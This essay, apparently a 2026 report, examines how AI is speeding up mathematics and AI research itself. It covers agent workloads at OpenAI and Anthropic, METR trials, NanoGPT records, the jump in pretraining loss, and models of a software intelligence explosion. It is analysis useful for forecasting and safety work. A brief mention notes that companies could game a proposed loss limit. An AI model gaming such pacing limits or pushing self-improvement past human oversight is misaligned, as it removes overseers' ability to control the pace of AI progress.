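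AI can also speed up explanation, which makes "years" uncertain. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a guide to the Riemann proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The 265-page draft is dated two days after the announcement and still leaves thirteen steps unproved. A version of the Lean proof available by 25 November has 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. People must still read the simplified material, but there may be much less of it.

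Deciding which new papers deserve attention has also become a bottleneck. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027, it lists 1,665, slightly more than its organisers had expected, despite a limit of five per author. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the limit to AI tools, which make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field.

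STOC's new rules also require authors to give their names, make their submissions public and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Watching every video would take one person about four months of full-time work, although reviewers need not watch them all. The videos shift some of the burden back to authors, who will find it hard to explain a proof they have not understood. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the organisers expect reviewers to make the judgments themselves. The organisers call the rules experiments, and it is not yet known whether the rules work.

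The growth extends well beyond mathematics. Researchers in many sciences post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before formal review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took nearly eight years and the second about two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. In October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large teams can take turns submitting.

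Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science entering the record depend on "human bandwidth" instead of on how much science people are doing. This fairly describes a bottleneck, and arXiv's staff would probably agree. But they and Avasthi disagree about whether to slow the flow of papers until the moderators can cope or change how science handles papers.

### Whether people need to understand the proofs

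Cohn thinks that human understanding is part of progress in mathematics, and that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which has had little impact because other mathematicians could not fully follow it. But many of them doubt that the proof is correct, and a computer check would remove that doubt. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, make a stronger version of the argument. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had gained a new insight, and they fear that mass-producing answers will make that sign unreliable.

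The opposite view is that once a computer has checked a proof, people can use the theorem whether or not they understand why it is true. Number theorists had already proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those became certain in November. New discoveries also came before people had understood the earlier ones. OpenAI's October release included a method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps. According to Aaronson's post of 25 November 2026, OpenAI proved seven weeks later that no method can have a smaller exponent, while people were still trying to read the October papers.

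Which view is right depends partly on what mathematics is for. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, lists understanding, sport, joy, education and applications as purposes that different mathematicians put first, and argues that AI cannot decide which of them matters to people. If the aim is human understanding, progress can go no faster than people can learn. For technology, a checked theorem or a faster algorithm may be enough, since engineers already rely on mathematics whose proofs they have never read. Cohn replies that people who don't understand an answer are unlikely to know what to ask next. The five problems in the table cannot show whether this is true, because people had posed all of them years before AI solved them.

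## AI research in 2025 and 2026, as automation begins

AI research is the other field in which machines already do part of the thinking. Unlike mathematics, it needs experiments, because nobody can work out on paper whether a change will make a model better. Researchers have to train a model with the change and measure the result, which takes a lot of computing power. Faster thinking therefore can't speed up AI research as directly as it can mathematics, though researchers don't have to grow cells or recruit patients for their experiments.

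### The test cycle of AI research

Companies train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Researchers look for changes to the model's design, data or training that improve the result.

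| Step | What happens | What mostly takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Researchers choose a change to test | Thought |
| Code | They write the change and fix the bugs | Thought, increasingly by AI |
| Training run | Computers train a model with the change | Computing |
| Analysis | Researchers compare it with a model that lacks the change | Thought, with some computing |
| Decision | They drop the idea, test it on a larger model or add it to the company's main one | Human judgement |

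The training run varies most in length. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a run now takes under a minute and a half. The pseudonymous commenter gw cites outside estimates that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months (*gw's Shortform*, 2026).

Researchers usually try an idea on small models first, but small tests can mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a change that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only on small models might drop it. Researchers have to test such ideas at close to full size, and even a rich company can afford only a few such tests at once.

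In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, which suggests that computing power was scarce. Those experiments may have been less valuable, though, since researchers had chosen not to run them before.

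### How fast progress was when people did the research

Epoch AI, a research group, combines AI models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In an early analysis, the group found that progress at the frontier had sped up by about 90% in April 2024. In a later comparison, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without a technique called reasoning. This difference is larger than the 90% speedup partly because it is between two kinds of model instead of two periods.

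OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them with much more reinforcement learning than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. The three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

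The evaluation group METR found a similar change in models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon originally doubled about every seven months, but doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2025.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a code editor, were not good enough to do much research in 2024, so the near doubling in the pace of progress came from an idea people had. Later accelerations are harder to interpret as a result, because another doubling could also come from a good idea rather than automation.

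### Inputs: how much work agents do

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, with agents often running at the same time. Until June, total agent time had been below human working time. The median researcher by agent use was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

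These figures have the same weakness as the spending totals for chips, because both measure research effort rather than what it achieves. An hour of an agent's work may achieve more than an hour of a person's, or nothing if the agent spends it on a mistake. OpenAI counts agents that other agents start, so a researcher could raise the total just by splitting one task among ten agents.

In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, their use had grown in every category of research work, including technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

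Agents have also removed some waiting. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other things. A researcher who gets an answer from an agent in five minutes may save a day of waiting for a colleague, even if the colleague would also have needed only five minutes to answer.

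### Why the amount of code overstates progress

According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This increase in code does not show that the company's research sped up by the same factor.

Writing code is one part of the research cycle. If it once took 30% of the time and now took none, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 times. People also write more code when it takes less effort, including tools and charts they would previously have done without. The amount of code is also a poor measure of its value. For example, one record in the NanoGPT speedrun came from changing a single setting from 30 to 15.

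Counting experiments comes a little closer to measuring progress, because an experiment can teach researchers something. OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for most of the increase. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

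### Tasks: what agents can finish

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents succeeded without help on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They need more help with longer tasks. In the six months to September, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Doubling an AI agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves, because someone has to check its work whether or not it succeeded. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task from scratch if the agent failed. Raising the success rate from 25% to 50% then raises the average time saved per task from 15 minutes to an hour.

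| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours | 1.07 |
| 46% | 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.5 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.8 hours | 3.75 |

With these numbers, agents were barely worth using in March and clearly worth using by November. Researchers can do better by choosing tasks agents are good at, or worse if they miss the agents' mistakes.

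Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that work had previously taken 26% of people's time and now took none, the company would have worked about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic based the 26% estimate on ratings by its own models, so the rapid rise is probably more reliable than the exact figure.

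METR's tests of publicly available models support the general trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### METR's trials with software developers

A randomised trial tests more directly whether AI speeds people up. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

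The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools are much better. But the gap between what developers believed and what happened is still a reason to distrust surveys in which researchers estimate their own speedup.

METR (2026) reported in February that developers in its later trials were keeping some tasks out because they expected AI to speed them up, which would make AI look less useful than it was. Many developers had also started running agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If a developer used to finish one task an hour and now works on four at once and finishes them in two hours, each task takes twice as long even though hourly output has doubled. METR is changing the design of its trials and exploring other methods, such as analysing records of what agents did.

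The available figures are informed guesses because there is no good recent trial. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering at leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and later about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. If engineering takes half of a project's time, making it 1.6 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.23 times as fast.

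### What the NanoGPT records show

The NanoGPT speedrun has a public history of every improvement, so people's contributions can be compared with those of agents. Contestants train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, using the same eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

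METR sorted the records by how original they were and where their ideas came from. Fairly simple changes contributed a factor of about 21 to the speedup. Methods that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing methods contributed a factor of 3, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. A lot of the progress therefore came from trying known ideas, which agents should be able to do well. But inventions became more common as contestants caught up with published research, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of those after January 2025.

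Four of the 77 records are credited jointly to an agent and a human. None involved a very original idea, but many recent human records didn't either, and four cases are too few for a useful comparison. One agent noticed that the software had been silently ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. The history leaves out failed attempts and the cost of running the agents, so it can't show how efficiently they worked.

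In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR looked for faster progress in seven public records, including the NanoGPT contest, a chess program and the exponent in the fastest known method for multiplying large matrices. By then AI agents had contributed five NanoGPT records. None of the seven had clearly sped up, although reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. METR noted that AI companies may be making discoveries they don't publish, and that Anthropic deliberately limits how much its public models help with building frontier AI.

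One of the seven, the matrix multiplication exponent, fell abruptly soon afterwards. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to about 2.371. The method in OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, a drop 50 times as large. Methods like this are often too slow to use on matrices of practical size, so the result may do nothing for AI training. But it shows that evidence that progress has not sped up can quickly go out of date.

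### Output: whether AI itself is improving faster

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its research had become significantly faster, but that it did not believe the pace had doubled. Doubling is an important threshold in the company's safety policy, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The policy treats progress as "dramatically accelerated" if two conditions hold. Capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation rather than extra computing power or some other input.

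By early November Anthropic was less sure that it was below the threshold, and stated in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, METR published an assessment based on months of access to the company's internal information. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read it as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Two commenters disputed how much of the acceleration was due to automation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that the data also fitted well with a sudden jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, progress has sped up by less than a factor of two, and some of the improvement came from building a larger model.

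The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a different objection in a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, by about the same amount, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later.

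If agents were already speeding up AI research a lot, OpenAI's progress should have accelerated a second time by now, and the Epoch index shows no obvious sign of that. The best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year, about the same as since late 2024. However, a model released in June depends on research from many months earlier, and OpenAI's agents did less work than its people until that month. Any effect of the agents' work since then would mostly appear in later models.

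### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The strongest sign of acceleration comes from pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate this. For each token in the sample, look up the probability p that the model gave to the correct token, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

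L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower loss L, also called log-perplexity, means better predictions. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.8 in another, its loss is (0.69 + 0.22) / 2, or about 0.46.

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The typical probability that models gave to the correct token therefore rose by 2% a year before February and by 17% a year afterwards. The loss fell further in the nine months after February than in the more than three years before.

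The factor of seven is uncertain because it depends on how one draws the lines. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten. Even a factor of ten would not mean that AI as a whole was improving ten times as fast, because this loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll also reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's index has a break in 2026. METR tentatively suggests that a model's scores also depend on how well it uses a long answer, which can improve without much change in loss.

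### Explanations for the faster fall

Automated research does not explain the start of the acceleration well. OpenAI's median researcher used agents only modestly at the beginning of 2026, and the company must have done most of its research in 2025 for a model that finished training around February 2026. Agents could have contributed more to the models of late 2026, so automation may have helped keep the loss falling quickly after something else started the acceleration.

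Larger training runs could have lowered the loss too. Researchers often describe the effect of computing power C with a scaling law:

L = E + B / C^a

E is the lowest loss that any model could reach, while B and a depend on the training method and data. If a is 0.05, ten times the computing power closes about 11% of the remaining gap to E, and the next tenfold increase closes about 11% of what is left. Steady growth in computing power should therefore make the loss fall more slowly over time, so larger runs can explain the change only if computing power suddenly started growing much faster.

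gw writes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before 2026, which would have left it with far more computing power than its models were using. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Once OpenAI had solved its problems with large training runs, it could have scaled up several times in quick succession.

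Human research may also have piled up during those two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers this backlog, together with the unused computing power, the default explanation.

A rough calculation shows that the backlog could be large enough to explain the recent fall in loss. The loss fell by about 0.19 in the four years from late 2022, or 0.047 a year on average. It fell by 0.117 in the last nine months, which is about two and a half years of average progress. Nine months of normal work plus a two-year backlog would give 2.75 years of progress. The data are therefore compatible with researchers working at the same pace throughout, but they don't prove that the backlog was the cause, because the average already includes the fast months.

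If the backlog explanation is right, the bottleneck before 2026 was getting large training runs to work. More ideas about pretraining would have achieved little, since OpenAI already had ideas that it couldn't use. But fixing those runs was an engineering problem, which faster engineers might have solved sooner.

Better data could also have contributed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. They think data may matter less for large models. They also cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many data improvements are easy to test, which would make them well suited to agents. Since OpenAI measures loss only on code, adding more code to the training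 data could lower that loss without improving the model's other abilities.

Part of the change could also be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokens hold more text, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later trend look steeper. The switch came too early to explain why the loss started falling faster in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement problems explain the whole pattern, and this seems right given how far the loss has fallen since.

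### Data that would separate the explanations

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. This is roughly what one would expect if a backlog caused much of OpenAI's sudden change. But the backlog doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss seemed to fall faster at all, so automation or larger runs may have affected both companies. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the comparison is limited.

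More detailed records would help far more, and OpenAI probably already has most of them.

| Explanation | Useful data | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Loss plotted against computing power, as Raschka requests | Old and new models lie on the same curve |
| A backlog of human research | The date when researchers first tested each improvement | Most of the improvements in the 2026 models date from 2024 and 2025 |
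| Automated research | Who or what proposed, coded and tested each improvement, and how often new ones arrive | Agents contributed to most of the gains, and improvements arrive faster for the same computing power |
| More code in the training data | Loss on other kinds of text | Loss fell quickly only on code |
| Measurement problems | Loss per character on a larger sample | The sudden change shrinks or disappears |

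Retraining old and new methods with the same computing power would separate the gains from better methods from the gains from larger runs. Davidson's example shows that a company would have to do this at several sizes, because a method that looks only slightly better in a small run may be much better in a large one. In that case, larger runs and better methods each increase the value of the other, so the credit cannot be divided exactly between them.

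The next year or two of data should also help show whether automation is the main cause. If it is, the loss should keep falling fast or fall faster as agents improve, unless computing power becomes the bottleneck. If the fall came mainly from a backlog, it should slow once OpenAI has used its old ideas and spare computing power. A limit on loss could spoil this test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can monitor them better. The loss might then stop falling for reasons unrelated to the pace of research. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such a limit as one measure among several, but warns that companies could game it.

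## How much faster fully automated AI research could go

By autumn 2026, AI had perhaps doubled the pace of AI research at one leading company, while people still set the priorities. Nobody can yet measure what would happen if AI did all of the research. Most estimates therefore extrapolate from past data, such as how quickly software improved as the number of researchers grew, or how much more factories produced when they added workers but not machines.

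### The slow corporations comparison

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* makes the case for a large speedup by comparing three imaginary AI companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | All at today's median for a leading AI company | Mixed, including some of the best | All as good as the world's best 100 |
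| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over the research, with 200,000 AI copies that think 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of work in a calendar year. SlowCorp has fewer and slower researchers than NormalCorp. The number of chips varies so that all three companies get the same total amount of computing.

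The author guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, so it would make at least ten times as much progress in a full year. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as much working time as NormalCorp, just as NormalCorp has 50 times as much as SlowCorp, and its staff advantage over NormalCorp is larger than NormalCorp's over SlowCorp. AutomatedCorp should therefore be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the author's best guess is 20 times.

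The comparison is a problem for the view that a shortage of computing power would stop fast researchers from achieving much. If that view is right, a company that lost 98% of its researcher time but kept all its computing power should hardly slow down. Anyone who finds that implausible but still holds the view has to explain why extra thinking would stop being useful at roughly the amount human researchers happen to supply.

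One possible reason is that companies already balance what they spend on staff and on chips. A wheat farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. The author doubts that this matters much for AI. Research computing grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and remained useful, and companies could not balance spending on chips against spending on faster researchers because they had no way to buy faster researchers. A commenter objected that the number of experiments close in size to the largest models had not grown over that period. If those experiments are the bottleneck, the growth in computing does little to support the author's view.

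The comparison also accounts for wasted effort in large teams. The number of staff increases fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 50-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. If λ, the exponent that measures how much parallel research adds, is 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger, each increase makes progress about three times as fast.

The picture of 50 years of work is a weaker part of the argument, and it may make the guess of 20 times too high. A company with 50 real years could run 200 three-month training runs one after another, learning from each before starting the next. AutomatedCorp could run only four, because its 50 years of work fit into one calendar year. The author tells readers to ignore any advantage from the extra calendar time, but that is hard to do when imagining what researchers could achieve in half a century.

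### When software progress feeds on itself

Progress might also keep accelerating after full automation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a company with a fixed supply of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But each improvement is harder to find than the one before, so this feedback may be too weak to keep progress accelerating.

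Forethought illustrates this with a company that starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the company's chips can then run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each later doubling requires.

| Researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes three times as many | Time | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
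|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of the workforce, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If it rises by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. With a first doubling of two months, infinitely many would fit into 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, but physical limits would end the process before then, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of engineers who run on their own chips.

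The general version uses a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The next doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes a month. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the whole series would finish in under three months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but the first five would still fit into 300 days and make software 32 times as good. Even a fading feedback loop could therefore bring a lot of progress at first.

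Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research effort grew. For chips, transistor counts grew 35% a year and effort 6.8%, which gives an r of about 5. For software, Epoch AI's central estimates are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best allocation of resources), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The image recognition estimate could be from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for limited computing power, Forethought considers 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for AI software.

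Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration. It gives about 65% for AI that designs better chips and 80% for AI and robots that build more of them. Its historical example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings. More people grew more food and thought of better ways to farm. But population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so this kind of acceleration can stop well before a physical limit.

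In all the software estimates, some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger experiments, because researchers had more computing power every year as well as more colleagues. That would make r lower for a company with a fixed supply of chips. On the other hand, the estimates measure only the reduction in computing power needed to do the same task, and leave out new abilities, which Forethought considers more important.

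New software also has to be built into a new model, which can take months to train. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that very fast acceleration became less likely when the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, added training time to its forecasting model. Forethought replies that better methods shorten training too, so if they double training efficiency, a three-month run takes six weeks. But companies have generally preferred to use such gains to make models more capable, and would have to give up some of that added capability to train faster.

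### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider technology as a whole. They ask how much research effort the world would need to fit a century of progress, at the pace of the recent past, into ten years. They use the same model of research effort and progress that economists apply to chips. They set λ at 0.75 and β, which measures how much harder improvement becomes as technology advances, at 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy since 1930. The calculation has five steps:

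1. Research effort has grown about 4% a year. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times that rate, so 0.75 / 2.4 × 4% = 1.25% a year.
2. A century in a decade means ten times that rate, or 12.5% a year.
3. Progress is proportional to effort to the power of 0.75, so making it ten times as fast straight away takes 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5 times the effort.
4. Technology then advances ten times as fast, and further progress also gets harder ten times as fast. To keep up, effort has to grow 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by 1.4^10 ≈ 29 over the decade.
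5. Together, 21.5 × 29 ≈ 620.

Without the sudden jump at the start, effort would have to double roughly every year, growing about 1,000-fold over the decade. The total also depends heavily on λ, so the table below uses different values of λ but keeps the ratio of β to λ the same.

| λ | Jump in effort at the start | Effort after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 290-fold |
| 0.75 | 21.5-fold | 620-fold |
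| 0.5 | 100-fold | 2,900-fold |
| 0.2 | 100,000-fold | 2.9 million-fold |

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply more than any of these. When they wrote, efficiency improvements let companies run about ten times as many copies of a given model on the same chips each year, and the supply of chips for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends could increase the number of AI researchers 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort. That is still a ten-million-fold increase, which in their model would bring over 300 years of progress.

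The argument assumes that the supply of skilled researchers has "historically driven and limited" technological progress, while allowing that institutions and culture mattered too. But the number of laboratories, instruments and factories grew along with the number of researchers, and by Jones's figures about a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. The historical record shows roughly what happened when everything grew together by 4% a year, so it can't establish what would happen if thought grew 620-fold without matching growth in equipment.

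### What AI researchers expected from 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about its scenario of a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. Most of them named the time needed to run experiments as the main bottleneck. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. They guessed that AI progress overall would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were.

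If a single exponent described how all that labour affects research speed, a twofold speedup would imply an exponent of 0.10, and a 20-fold speedup would imply 0.44. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a much higher exponent of 0.75, which would give a speedup of about 160-fold. However, their figure comes from the whole economy, where equipment grew along with the number of researchers.

The interviewees also suggested ways to get more out of the same chips. Automated researchers could watch every experiment constantly, stop the unpromising ones early and fix bugs in the code. They could read the entire literature before choosing what to test. They could put more work into areas that need little computing, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular use) and the software that lets models use tools. Small experiments would benefit most, because writing the code for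 them often takes longer than running them.

They disagreed about how much this would help. One thought people were already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limited how much better anyone could get. Another thought a few experiments were worth far more than the rest, and that AI might find more of them. Small experiments can also miss important methods. For example, training on human feedback made chatbots much more useful, but it might have shown no benefit on models as small as GPT-1 or GPT-2.

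Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They answered before AI agents did much research, and their speedup figures are guesses about a situation nobody had seen. Their view of computing power has held up reasonably well, since OpenAI still expected it to be a bottleneck in 2026.

### Putting a ceiling on the speedup

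Economists often describe bottlenecks with the CES production function, which stands for constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is cognitive labour. All three start at 1. Setting the weight α to 0.5 makes both inputs matter equally at the start. The important number is ρ (rho), which measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the inputs can replace each other only partly, and extra labour eventually stops helping unless computing power grows as well.

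For example, if ρ = −0.2, K stays at 1 and L rises to 900, then L^ρ is about 0.26. The average of 1 and 0.26 is 0.63, and 0.63^(−5) is about 10, so progress is ten times as fast. If labour becomes infinite, L^ρ falls to zero, the average falls to 0.5, and progress is 0.5^(−5) = 32 times as fast. Progress can't go faster than that without more chips, however many researchers there are and however clever or quick they are.

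| ρ | Speedup from 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | None |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |

When ρ is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a project where thinking takes half the time. The interviewees' guesses range from 2 to 20, which corresponds to ρ from −1 to about −0.07, so they are compatible with almost any ceiling on the speedup.

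Estimates of ρ from ordinary industry range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon end. Forethought gives several reasons why AI research may be different. The industrial studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, so they are weak evidence about a change of a thousand or a million. They measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers could also be faster and more able. They also tend to cover short periods. Over decades, firms find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of, and ρ looks closer to zero. Fast researchers might similarly reorganise their work in days or weeks.

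The most important difference between AI research and a washing machine factory is that AI researchers can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they double the efficiency of training, they can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips. The number of experiments, which is the input that matters, can therefore grow even if the number of chips doesn't. A factory can't double the productivity of its presses through research alone, at least not quickly.

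Sceptics answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest models are useful, and that computing power limits how many can be run. Forethought points out that as the largest training runs grew, there was enough computing power for fewer experiments near that size, yet progress in algorithms had not slowed. This is a good reply to the strongest version of the objection. But methods that work much better at large scale would still be hard to find with small tests, and nobody knows how much future progress depends on them.

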